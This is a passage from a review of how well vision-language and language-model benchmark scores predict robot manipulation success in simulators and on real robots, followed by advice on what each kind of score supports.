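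The score that best predicts success also depends on the tasks. *Robobench* (2025) compared eight models' scores on several abilities with the success of policies built with the *VLM4VLA* method. Perception scores predicted success best on CALVIN, while scores for knowing how to use an object did so on LIBERO.

There is evidence on the other side. *VLA Foundry* (2026) reports that a policy built on Qwen3-VL 2B did better than the team's own version, trained from scratch, and beat the team's previous robot policy by more than 20 percentage points. The vision-language model may not account for all of that gain, because the new and previous policies may differ in other ways. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a vision-language model marked the target in the image with a dot for the policy to use. The dots raised strict success from 27.9% to about 34%, and the results for the three models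 tested were within one point of each other. A robot may need a model that points well enough, but gain little from one that points better.

### From simulators to real robots

Rankings from one simulator carry over to another only if the two are similar. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, placed 44 policies from four simulated benchmarks on one scale. They tested the scale by hiding a policy's results on one benchmark and predicting them from the others. The predictions were off by 6.8 points on average, and the scale ordered pairs of hidden policies correctly 71% to 85% of the time. However, results on LIBERO, which uses one robot arm, were misleading as predictors of results on RoboTwin 2.0, which uses two. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% of LIBERO trials but ranked 38th of 44 overall.

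Moving objects can be enough to lower a policy's score. Jiang and colleagues placed CALVIN's blocks at random positions from the range used in training, instead of the fixed positions used in the official test. X-VLA, one of the policies, then completed an average of 3.14 of five tasks, down from 4.17.

Evidence from real robots is more limited. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure that researchers can calculate from a model and a reference dataset without moving a robot. The measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the real-world success of five policies on 40 tasks, but with so few policies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.99. Yang and colleagues report that in tests at more than a hundred real-world sites, rankings agreed only weakly between different types of robot.

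Guo and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. Each set had only eight instructions, and the new ones were not matched versions of the old ones, but the drop is in the same direction as in the simulator.

### Progress without robot training

The best argument for trusting general ability is that general models have become much better at controlling robots, even though nobody trained them for a particular robot or task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested this on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for two-armed robots. The language model chose each gripper position itself, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. The table compares success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the 40 public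 robot policies at the time:

| Type of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 0.0% | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 0.0% | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 0.0% | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 1.7% | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 2.8% | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 0.9% | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra had a higher average than all 40 policies, but unlike them, it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Its strengths were what one would expect from a language model. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging number blocks to make the largest number, compared with 4.7% for the best policy. It built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy.

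Progress has been fast. In Yang and colleagues' ranking of 44 policies, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranks 39th, and Astra, released five months later, ranks sixth. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, while the best specialized policy in the ranking scored 42%. In Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra followed route instructions correctly in 92% of simulated runs but still had difficulty directly controlling a robot hand's fingers.

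This is good evidence that general progress carries over to robots, but weaker evidence that a language score predicts which model will benefit. GPT-5.5 completed 72% of UniETP's household planning tasks when the harness gave full help, about as many as the other leading models, yet it succeeded in fewer than 1% of RoboDojo's trials. Its planning score was therefore a very poor guide to its manipulation ability, and planning scores gave no reason to expect Astra's jump.

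Scores like these also depend on the set-up, and Astra's 22.5% is for a run without demonstrations. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a strong harness with examples in the prompt and a large enough budget can raise scores on many isolated benchmarks close to the maximum, so readers should interpret success on them with increasing care.

### What may be inferred from each kind of score

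A language score, including one for questions about pictures, is useful for making a shortlist:

- Drop models that are far behind. In the Arena, a gap of more than five points on spatial questions predicted the better planner in 27 of 30 pairs.
- Don't choose between models within about five points of each other. Run both on tasks like the intended ones.
- Don't infer that a model can handle objects. If the model must steer the arm, use a test in which it writes the movements and a program checks them against the arm.

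A simulator score is evidence about one model in one harness with one controller:

- Run the controller without the planner, and credit the planner only with the difference.
- Run the tasks with an empty instruction, and again with the objects in swapped positions. If the score barely changes without the instruction, it doesn't measure understanding. If it collapses after the swap, the robot has probably memorized positions.
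- Expect the ranking to hold in a similar simulator with a similar robot, and check it again for anything else.

A robot score is the most direct evidence, but it applies to the robot, tasks and conditions of the trial:

- Don't assume that the ranking holds for another type of robot.
- Attribute the result to the language model only if somebody ran the same robot with a different planner, or with none.
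- Don't count a failure against the planner until someone has checked whether the robot could have carried out a correct plan.
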